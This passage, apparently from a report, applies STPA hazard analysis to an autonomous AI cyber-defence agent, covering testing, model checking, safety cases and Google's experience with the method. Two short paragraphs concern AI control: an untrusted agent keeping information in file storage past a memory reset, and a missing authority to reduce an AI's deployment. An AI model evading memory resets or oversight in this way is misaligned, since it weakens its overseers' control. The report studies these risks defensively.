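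The example is a simulated drone that delivers a parcel in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and leave the parcel within half a metre of the target. The policy trained for 20 million time steps. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, where the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach a point the same distance behind it.

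With one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 runs. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded in 90%. With one tree and increasing wind, it succeeded in 100% of runs at 2.25 metres per second, 95% at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to one UCA, in which the policy did not steer away strongly enough, although in wind it sometimes steered too strongly.

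They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. That seems generous, because the drone failed in 5% of runs at that wind speed. Even in still air, where every run counted as a success, it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit. The success rate measured whether the drone arrived, not whether it kept that distance. The utility would make the same mistake if it counted contained attacks and ignored the minutes without plant readings.

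Senczyszyn and colleagues then added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results of this retraining to later work, so the case shows how to search for weaknesses but not whether the retraining fixed them. They also say the method cannot give formal guarantees for neural policies and may miss rare cases.

A network defender would need different phases, such as normal work, investigation, containment and recovery. Unlike the drone, it can be in several at once, with one computer under investigation while another is being rebuilt. It would also face different disturbances, such as late, missing or excessive alerts, and commands that fail or reach the wrong machine. These problems often occur together, because an attacker who controls a computer can silence its alerts and block commands to it.

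The number of combinations grows quickly. Six kinds of disturbance at five levels each give 15,625 combinations, or 312,500 runs at 20 runs per combination. A fast simulator might complete that many runs, but an emulated network with two-hour runs could not.

The hardest change is accounting for an attacker who, unlike the wind acting on the drone, can study the agent and strike when its policy is weakest. Tests that use a grid of fixed disturbances therefore also need an opponent that searches for the agent's mistakes, either a second learned policy or a team of people.

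### QinetiQ's process for military agents

The ARCD programme had different people build and evaluate its defence agents. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, Frazer-Nash led the work on the agents, while QinetiQ, a British defence company, ran the experiments and evaluation. QinetiQ developed a six-phase process for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, in which evaluators repeat cycles of testing and refinement, look for evidence that reduces uncertainty, and update a list of the main risks.

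In a demonstration, Frazer-Nash and two partners trained agents to defend a military communications network. QinetiQ tested the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, then the best one in a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Both environments contained two types of automated attacker and a range of network users with four mission objectives.

The evaluators measured how well the users met those objectives. They started with a network that had no attacks and no defence agent, then measured the damage from attacks and how well the agent could recover from it. They also ran the agent without any attack to measure the harm it did by itself, and checked how it performed in different scenarios.

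The utility could copy this directly by measuring the hours in which tank levels and chlorine stay within limits, then comparing quiet weeks with and without the agent. An agent that isolates ten healthy computers a day would look disruptive even if it had never missed an attack.

When QinetiQ moved the agent to PalisAIDE, the evaluators found mismatches between the configurations of the two environments. They also found that more varied training could make agents more robust. QinetiQ gives no figures, so the size of the performance loss is unclear. Knowing about the mismatches is still useful to a buyer, because a poor result in the realistic environment may come from them as well as from a weak agent.

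### Checking every case of a small rule

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Abdulkhaleq's dissertation connects model checking to STPA with an algorithm that derives unsafe software scenarios from the analysis and translates them into constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true.

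The utility could check the monitor on its isolation tool, which approves or refuses the agent's requests. Suppose the monitor allows the agent to isolate the workstation if the latest status report said "yes". The model needs three facts: whether the workstation is connected, whether the backup works, and whether the latest report was "yes" or "no". That makes eight states. The events that change them are a failure or repair of the backup, a new report, an isolation and a release. In temporal logic, CC-2 becomes

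$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{isolate} \Rightarrow \textit{backup})$$

where **G** means "at every moment". The formula requires the backup to work whenever the tool isolates the workstation.

The rule fails if the backup breaks 20 seconds after a "yes" report and the agent requests isolation before the next report is due. Random tests would seldom hit that gap of less than a minute, but an attacker could create it by breaking the backup first. The engineers can correct the rule by having the monitor query the backup whenever the agent makes a request.

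The corrected rule satisfies the formula, but another check shows that the workstation can still be isolated while the backup is broken, because the backup may fail ten minutes after a safe isolation. The UCA table has no entry for this, so the analyst adds UCA-20: the agent keeps the workstation isolated after the backup has failed [H-1, H-3].

The check requires no knowledge of the neural policy. In the model, the agent may request isolation at any moment and for any reason, so the result holds whatever the policy decides. But this only works for constraints that prohibit an action. CC-3 requires the agent to isolate a compromised computer in time, and the modelled agent might never request isolation. To prove CC-3, the engineers would have to model the policy itself, with inputs from 309 machines. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that methods for verifying neural networks scale badly and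 usually need simplified policies.

The remaining obstacle is that CC-3 depends on whether an attacker controls the machine, but the policy receives only alerts and logs. More computing power would not change this. Engineers could at best prove that the policy responds to a given alert, which helps little if the attacker never triggers it.

A model check also assumes that the real tool behaves like the model. Barbieri and colleagues instead check the agent's actual plan. Before any action runs, a separate program compares the ordered steps with a fixed rule. Their prototype has one rule, which requires the agent to collect evidence before it isolates a production machine. The utility could write CC-15 as a similar rule for rebuilding a computer. It can then use a model check to find flaws in the rule and a plan check to apply it to each plan.

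### What 3,000 clean runs are worth

Suppose the utility runs its CC-2 test 3,000 times under randomly chosen conditions, and the agent never breaks the constraint. If the true chance of a violation in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

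If 3,000 runs produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1% per run. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than 5%.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate | Time on one emulated network, at two hours a run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 40 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | nearly 7 years |

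The drone's 20 successes in still air are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. If a constraint must hold at each of the utility's 15 or so daily alarms, that rate would mean a violation about every two months.

The runs also have to be independent. Nyberg and colleagues' agents always choose the same action for the same input, so replaying one recorded attack to one of them 3,000 times would count as one run. If the agent breaks the constraint and the supplier retrains it, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

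The limit applies only to the mixture of situations in the test. If the backup was broken in 30 of the 3,000 runs, the limit for that situation, which CC-2 is meant to cover, is about 10%. The utility should run most of its tests on the dangerous rows of the context table, however rare they are in ordinary operation.

As with false alarms, the calculation does not hold for an attacker who adapts. An attacker who has worked out how to cause a sequence of events may trigger it on the first night, even if it would occur only once in a million random runs.

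Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, distrusts accident probabilities more generally. Boeing estimated one battery failure on the 787 per 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours. She proposes asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without assigning a probability. The 3,000 runs are better evidence than an expert's guess because their outcomes were observed. But applying the test results to the plant depends on assumptions that the utility can only keep checking.

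### Watching the assumptions in operation

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. The indicators come from the hazard analysis, so they are specific to one system. NASA collected 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle before the loss of Columbia, and none helped predict it.

The utility's analyst already has a list of assumptions from earlier steps. She gives each one an indicator and a response:

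| Assumption | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The backup view works | Missing or "no" status reports, and a monthly drill | Suspend the agent's permission to isolate the workstation |
| About ten of the day's alarms are false | Isolations that analysts reverse | Review the detector and the agent's settings |
| Commands take effect | Commands without independent confirmation | Repair the tool before relying on it again |
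| An intruder needs 15 minutes to reach the plant network | Fastest time in exercises and in reports from other organisations | Recalculate the time for approval |
| The operator answers within two minutes | Measured response times, especially at night | Change the staffing or the rule |
| The tank lasts 20 minutes | Demand at the yearly peak | Shorten the permitted isolations |

If the number of reversed isolations falls from ten a day to two, the detector may have improved, or analysts may have stopped checking isolations. In the second case, healthy computers may be staying offline or coming back only when their isolation expires. Rechecking a few isolations each week would distinguish the two cases.

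An indicator is useless if nobody acts on it. A 1982 audit of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal recorded many of the faults that contributed to the 1984 chemical release, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, but the company never made sure that anyone corrected them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that cooled the chemical, staff raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the warning. A security team would make the same mistake if it silenced a status report because the report kept showing that a constraint did not hold.

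Leveson also recommends planning responses to changes that people can foresee, which she calls signposts. Different changes send the utility's analyst back to different steps:

- If the supplier retrains the agent, the UCAs stay the same, but the engineers have to repeat the tests and review the loss scenarios.
- If the agent gains a new tool or the utility changes its logging software, the analyst returns to the control structure.
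- If an office computer takes on work for the plant, she updates the list of essential machines and every context that depends on it.
- If the utility dismisses the staff who could defend the network by hand, she returns to the losses.

Leveson and Thomas note that engineers who keep the links between results (traceability) can change a design without redoing the whole analysis. Unplanned changes are harder to catch, so the analyst should also review the full list of assumptions at regular intervals.

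### Putting the results into a safety case

The utility's managers and the health regulator need a safety case, because they will not read 3,000 test logs. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The top claim in its safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. Two claims support it, one for operation inside the defined conditions and one for operation outside them.

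The utility's defined conditions would include a working backup, an operator on duty and the current logging software. The utility argues in the case that it has controlled each of the five hazards under those conditions, and links each argument to constraints, requirements and test results. For operation outside those conditions, it has to explain how the agent detects that the backup has failed and what the agent does then. Hawkins and colleagues also want separate arguments for confidence in the main inputs, such as reasons to believe that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. For that argument, the utility would state, among other things, who took part in the analysis.

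Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl. In their templates, claims rest on arguments and evidence, and reviewers record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or to believe the opposite. The utility's case for CC-2 might contain these:

| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model check of the monitor's rule | The real tool may differ from the model | Test the tool on an emulated network |
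| 3,000 clean runs | Few began with a broken backup | Add runs that do |
| 3,000 clean runs | The attacker did not adapt | Give the rule to an outside team and ask them to defeat it |
| Monthly drill with the backup | The operators knew when it would happen | Hold some drills unannounced, at times of low demand |

A safety case can become a defence of a finished design. Leveson and Thomas warn that when engineers leave safety to the end, they find flaws too late to fix and look for arguments that the flaws do not matter. The analyst can reduce this risk by starting the case while the supplier can still change the agent, and by letting unanswered doubts delay deployment. Known risks that the utility has accepted and recorded also belong in the case.

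The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues covers work before deployment and focuses on a single autonomous system. The utility would have to add its own plan for monitoring the agent in service, and a further argument if it bought a second agent. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. At the utility, the managers and the regulator have to agree on one, including how often the town can tolerate losing plant readings and for how many minutes.

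## What is known about how well STPA works

A limited search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no STPA of a complete autonomous cyber defence system, though a supplier or a defence ministry may have an unpublished one. The evidence on how well STPA works therefore comes from other kinds of system, some much more like a defence agent than others.

### The nearest published work

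A 2023 survey by Qi and colleagues covered 31 papers that combined STPA with machine learning or robotics. The papers deal mostly with self-driving vehicles, ships and robots, and none concerns a system that defends a network, though the survey could have missed work on security operations because of its date and scope. Only four of the 31 went on to derive test cases, and an analysis that ends with a list of requirements doesn't show whether they work.

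Security researchers have mostly used STPA to study attacks. *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2021) examined what cyber attacks could do to a nuclear power plant, using a test-bed of its condensate water system. This resembles the plant side of the utility, but without an automated defender. *Using Active STPA in Cybersecurity Data Analysis* (Kusumoto and Lahoz, 2024) adapts STPA for aerospace research organisations and is a closer match for the security team's side. Analysts identify and rank the organisation's computer assets, then carry out the usual four steps. After an incident, they return to the analysis, question its assumptions and update it.

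*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) observes that training environments let agents isolate machines, block addresses and restore computers, yet few researchers have asked whether these actions would work in practice or should be automated. STPA addresses part of that question by showing when each action would do harm. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* reports that autonomous incident response still has no formal safety guarantees when conditions change or an attacker manipulates the agent. It calls for execution boundaries that prevent irreversible failures. The utility's controller constraints serve roughly the same purpose.

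### Comparisons with other methods

STPA's advocates say that it finds more causes of accidents than older methods do, but such counts can mislead because they depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. One analyst might record "the agent's list of backups is wrong" as a single scenario, while another splits it into five according to how the list went wrong. Qi and colleagues compared their DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA mainly by the size of the control structures, using another team's published analysis of an emergency brake as the baseline. They reasoned that a diagram with more control actions may lead to more UCAs, which is possible, but a larger diagram could also just take longer to check.

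Comparisons with security methods have similar limits. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* applies the original and extended versions of STPA-Sec to the same case, but the people who designed the extension also made the comparison. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) compares STPA-Sec with two established methods on a ship's ballast water control system. STRIDE sorts threats into six types, such as impersonation and denial of service. In CORAS, analysts draw diagrams that lead from a threat to the harm it does. Analysts using STPA-Sec look for changes to the system's design that would make an attack less likely or impossible.

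Applied to the water utility, the methods would probably direct attention to different problems. This table follows from how each one works and does not report a trial:

| Method | Where the analyst starts | What she would readily find | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Each component | The workstation's network card fails | An isolation that works as designed |
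| Fault tree analysis | One accident | Combinations of failures that empty the tank | An accident nobody thought to put at the top |
| STRIDE | Each part of the system and each connection | An attacker forges an isolation command | A genuine command that does harm |
| STPA | Each command | A correct isolation blinds the operators | A programming error in the login server |

A utility with time for two methods should therefore choose two that start the analysis from different points. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reaches a similar conclusion for AI developers and combines three methods. However, it ruled out fault trees and failure mode analysis on theoretical grounds, without testing what they would find.

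A convincing comparison would give separate teams equal training, equal time and the same description of a system that had already had an accident. The teams would not know about the accident, and an outsider would judge whether their results covered it. Even ordinary critical reviews are scarce. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023) notes that real-world examples and practical guidance are still hard to find.

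### Google's experience

Google has published an unusually detailed account of using STPA on ordinary software. Its engineers first used the method in 2020. One of them, Ruben Barroso, has spent five years analysing dozens of internal systems with STPA and a related method for investigating accidents, according to *STPA for Software Workshop* by Klein, Barroso and Holthaus.

One of these systems resembles the utility's defence agent because it takes resources away from running services without asking anyone. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, written by Google engineers and published by USENIX, describes a program that monitors how much of its computing quota each service uses and reduces quotas that look too high. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a large cut. It waited several weeks before making the cut to give people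 time to object, but nobody had set it up to notify them. The cut caused a significant outage.

The program followed its rule correctly, as the utility's agent did on the night the tank emptied. Google's engineers had paid close attention to the calculation of new quotas and much less to the feedback it relied on. They report finding the same imbalance in many systems. The example also shows how the utility's two-minute warning could fail, because the delay doesn't help if the message never reaches the operator.

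The best figures on the effort STPA takes come from its use on a system that copies road closures from an outside supplier onto Google Maps. The software compared each new file of closures with the previous one and passed on the differences. If an attempt to add a new closure to the map failed, the next file would still contain that closure, so the software would detect no difference and never try again. Google Maps would then send drivers down a road closed for a parade.

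The developers had approved this design before they tried STPA. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that the first session took an hour and a half and found three flaws. Five engineers eventually spent about 27 hours between them and found seven, having analysed roughly 20% of the control structure. The 27 hours included fixing the flaws, which only meant rewriting a design document because nobody had built the system yet. (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, put the figure at 26.)

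Google goes further and says that the method has prevented incidents. Klein and his co-presenters showed a picture of a missing road closure with the words "This incident never happened". Klein (2025) writes in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that his team "prevented major incidents", but he gives no number. The flaws were evidently real, and design review had missed at least some of them. It is harder to know whether they would have caused major incidents, because testing or a small fault might have exposed them early. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, an essay on software reliability, argues that all such work only improves the odds. Measuring that improvement would require many similar systems, some analysed with STPA and some without.

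An amateur writing on the blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to the system behind an Amazon Web Services outage, using limited public information, and reports that the analysis would have uncovered the problems. This suggests that an outsider can follow the steps. It is only weak evidence that STPA can find problems in advance, because the writer was working backwards from a known outage and so already knew which of Amazon's many systems to analyse.

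Learning the method has been harder than the 27 hours suggest. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop came, and most of those who did never tried STPA on their own system. In an earlier class, seven participants modelled seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. Google can afford in-house experts to help beginners, but a water utility would probably have to hire an expert or share one with neighbouring utilities.

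### Studies of AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also applied STPA to several AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a program that doses insulin for people with diabetes, and tools that generate images from text. The insulin program is similar to the defence agent in that developers are training it by reinforcement learning and it is meant to adjust doses without a person approving each one. The lead analyst met monthly for eight months with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom was developing the dosing algorithms. For the sepsis system, she relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper.

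The steps of STPA worked for all three, but the analysts had to adapt them because models can be opaque and their capabilities uncertain. They also found less agreement about what counts as harm than in aviation, where everyone wants to avoid a crash. This is less of a problem for the utility, because everyone agrees that an empty tank is harmful. The conclusions come largely from the analysts' reflections on their own work, so they are better evidence of whether the method is usable than of whether it made the systems safer.

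*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines a set of controls around an AI agent that its developers do not trust. In one UCA, the agent uses file storage to keep information after its memory has been reset. The analysis links this action to twelve hazards. The utility's analyst could check for a similar problem in a language-model agent that writes notes into the logs it later reads, because restarting the agent might not remove a bad instruction.

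*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers an AI coding agent working inside a company that develops AI models. Alongside STPA, its analysts used a related method to look for gaps in developers' published safety arrangements, and listed about 50 points to resolve. For example, they found a named authority that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could reduce it. They studied a generic company using public documents, so a real developer may have filled that gap without announcing it. The utility can check its own rules for the same gap by asking who may widen the agent's permissions and who may withdraw them.

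### Language models as assistants to the analyst

A language model seems suited to filling in the hundreds of table cells in an STPA analysis. Qi and colleagues trace the first attempt to use ChatGPT this way to a 2023 study of a self-driving vehicle. Klein describes STPA as a "question-prompting engine", and a model can produce questions. But it may make up plausible answers when it lacks facts that only the operators know, such as that the workstation has no backup.

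The utility could measure a model's error rate before relying on it. In this invented trial, the analyst gives a model the control structure but not her 20 UCAs, and it returns 30. Sixteen match hers. She shows the other 14 to the operators and the security team, who accept five as real and reject nine. The known total is now 25 UCAs:

| | Real UCAs found | Real UCAs missed | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|
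| Analyst | 20 of 25 | 5 (20%) | 0 |
| Model | 21 of 25 | 4 (16%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The model missed fewer unsafe control actions (UCAs) than the analyst did, but nearly a third of its entries were wrong. If she had marked the model's list against her own, she would have counted its five useful additions as errors. The true miss rates may be higher than those measured, because there may be UCAs that neither of them found.

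False entries take time to review, but people can see them and remove them. Omissions are more dangerous because a full table looks finished even when entries are missing. The analyst should therefore write her own list first, then use the model to test it. If she starts with the model's list, she may not look for what it left out.

### Objections to the method

Engineers who are used to fault trees often object that STPA gives no probabilities. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) gives the usual reply that calculating the probability of an accident means leaving out causes that are not random or have no data. The supplier's failure to penalise isolating the workstation is one such cause, because it is a fixed feature of the training and has no meaningful failure rate.

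*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that multiply together low failure probabilities, often supplied by the manufacturer, and then ignore the risk. But a utility still has to decide whether to spend its money on a backup workstation or a better detector, and STPA's list of scenarios doesn't settle that. Google's engineers rank scenarios by how many ways they can occur and, more importantly, by how much they would cost to prevent. Counting the ways is a crude guide, since one common cause can matter more than ten rare ones.

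The utility can use probabilities where it has data. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects them for loss of control because there are no past catastrophes to count, but acknowledges that analysts of cyber misuse have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of threat intelligence. The utility could use estimates of how often intruders steal passwords to help rank its scenarios, but not to decide which scenarios to include.

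Another criticism is that the result depends on who does the analysis. The same study concedes that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. It argues that STPA makes their judgements open to audit, but this is true only of the judgements they write down. An auditor can question why the login server is on the list of essential machines, but will have trouble noticing a machine that the analyst never considered. The attackers in the drone wargame noticed a hazard that the defenders had missed, so using a second team is probably a better remedy than auditing the first.

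Google's figures support the reply on effort. Its analysis covered 20% of the control structure and found seven flaws in 27 hours, or just under four hours per flaw. If the rest took proportionally as long, a complete analysis would take about 135 hours, or three to four weeks of one person's time. This agrees with the "engineer-weeks" per analysis that Google's engineers report elsewhere. The figures come from enthusiasts at a company with trained facilitators, and they exclude the time needed to learn the method.

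Klein says Google's engineers also seldom complete an STPA, because they find so much in the first fifth. His colleague Jeffrey Snover presents this as a necessary departure from the stricter approach taught at MIT. That makes sense for a map service, where the company can correct most mistakes later. The utility could save time in the same way by analysing the workstation and the login server first, but it should not then tell the regulator that it has analysed the whole system.

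Finishing an STPA does not prove that it is complete, because an analyst can still overlook a context or a cause. Klein and colleagues therefore overstate the method's output when they describe it as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* partly addresses this problem by translating UCAs into temporal logic, so that engineers can build and check a model of safe behaviour, but the check covers only the UCAs somebody has written down. The best evidence on completeness comes from the wargame and counts against the method. The defenders had completed an STPA-Sec and still failed to anticipate 11 of their opponents' attacks.

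Many constraints do not depend on the attacker's methods, so a diagram drawn months ago can still help against an opponent who adapts. For example, the operators need another view of the plant before anyone isolates the workstation, however the attacker got in. Security specialists may also doubt that the diagram will stay useful, and revising it is a weaker answer to them. Diemert and Weber consider changes to the structure at design time, and Kusumoto and Lahoz return to the analysis after an incident, but an attacker can move faster than either.

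That argument holds as long as the attacker works through the controllers on the diagram. If he creates an administrator account on the isolation tool, he becomes a controller that the analyst never drew. The agent could then obey all its constraints while the attacker isolates the workstation directly. The utility needs ordinary security monitoring to notice the new account. Published trials have yet to show how well STPA constraints work against an opponent who keeps adapting to a defence agent.

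The most worrying objection is that an organisation may carry out STPA for its own sake, without checking whether it reduces risk. Kroll and colleagues warn against such "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They favour the systems approach to safety that STPA belongs to, but their warning applies to STPA too. An analysis that lists 20 UCAs and a constraint for each can look reassuring even if the isolation tool enforces none of the constraints.

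Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The version in the 737 MAX had important differences that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A supplier could make the same mistake by offering the utility an STPA of its agent done for another customer, whose operators had two workstations. Every entry might be correct for that customer, and UCA-2 would look like a minor problem.

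The available remedies are organisational. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior staff with responsibility for safety, a culture that tolerates habitual critics, and an honest review after every near miss. At the utility, the habitual critic might be the operator who keeps asking what happens if her screen goes dark at night. The recommendations are drawn from past disasters, which provide some evidence, but not from a trial showing that organisations with these arrangements use STPA better than others.
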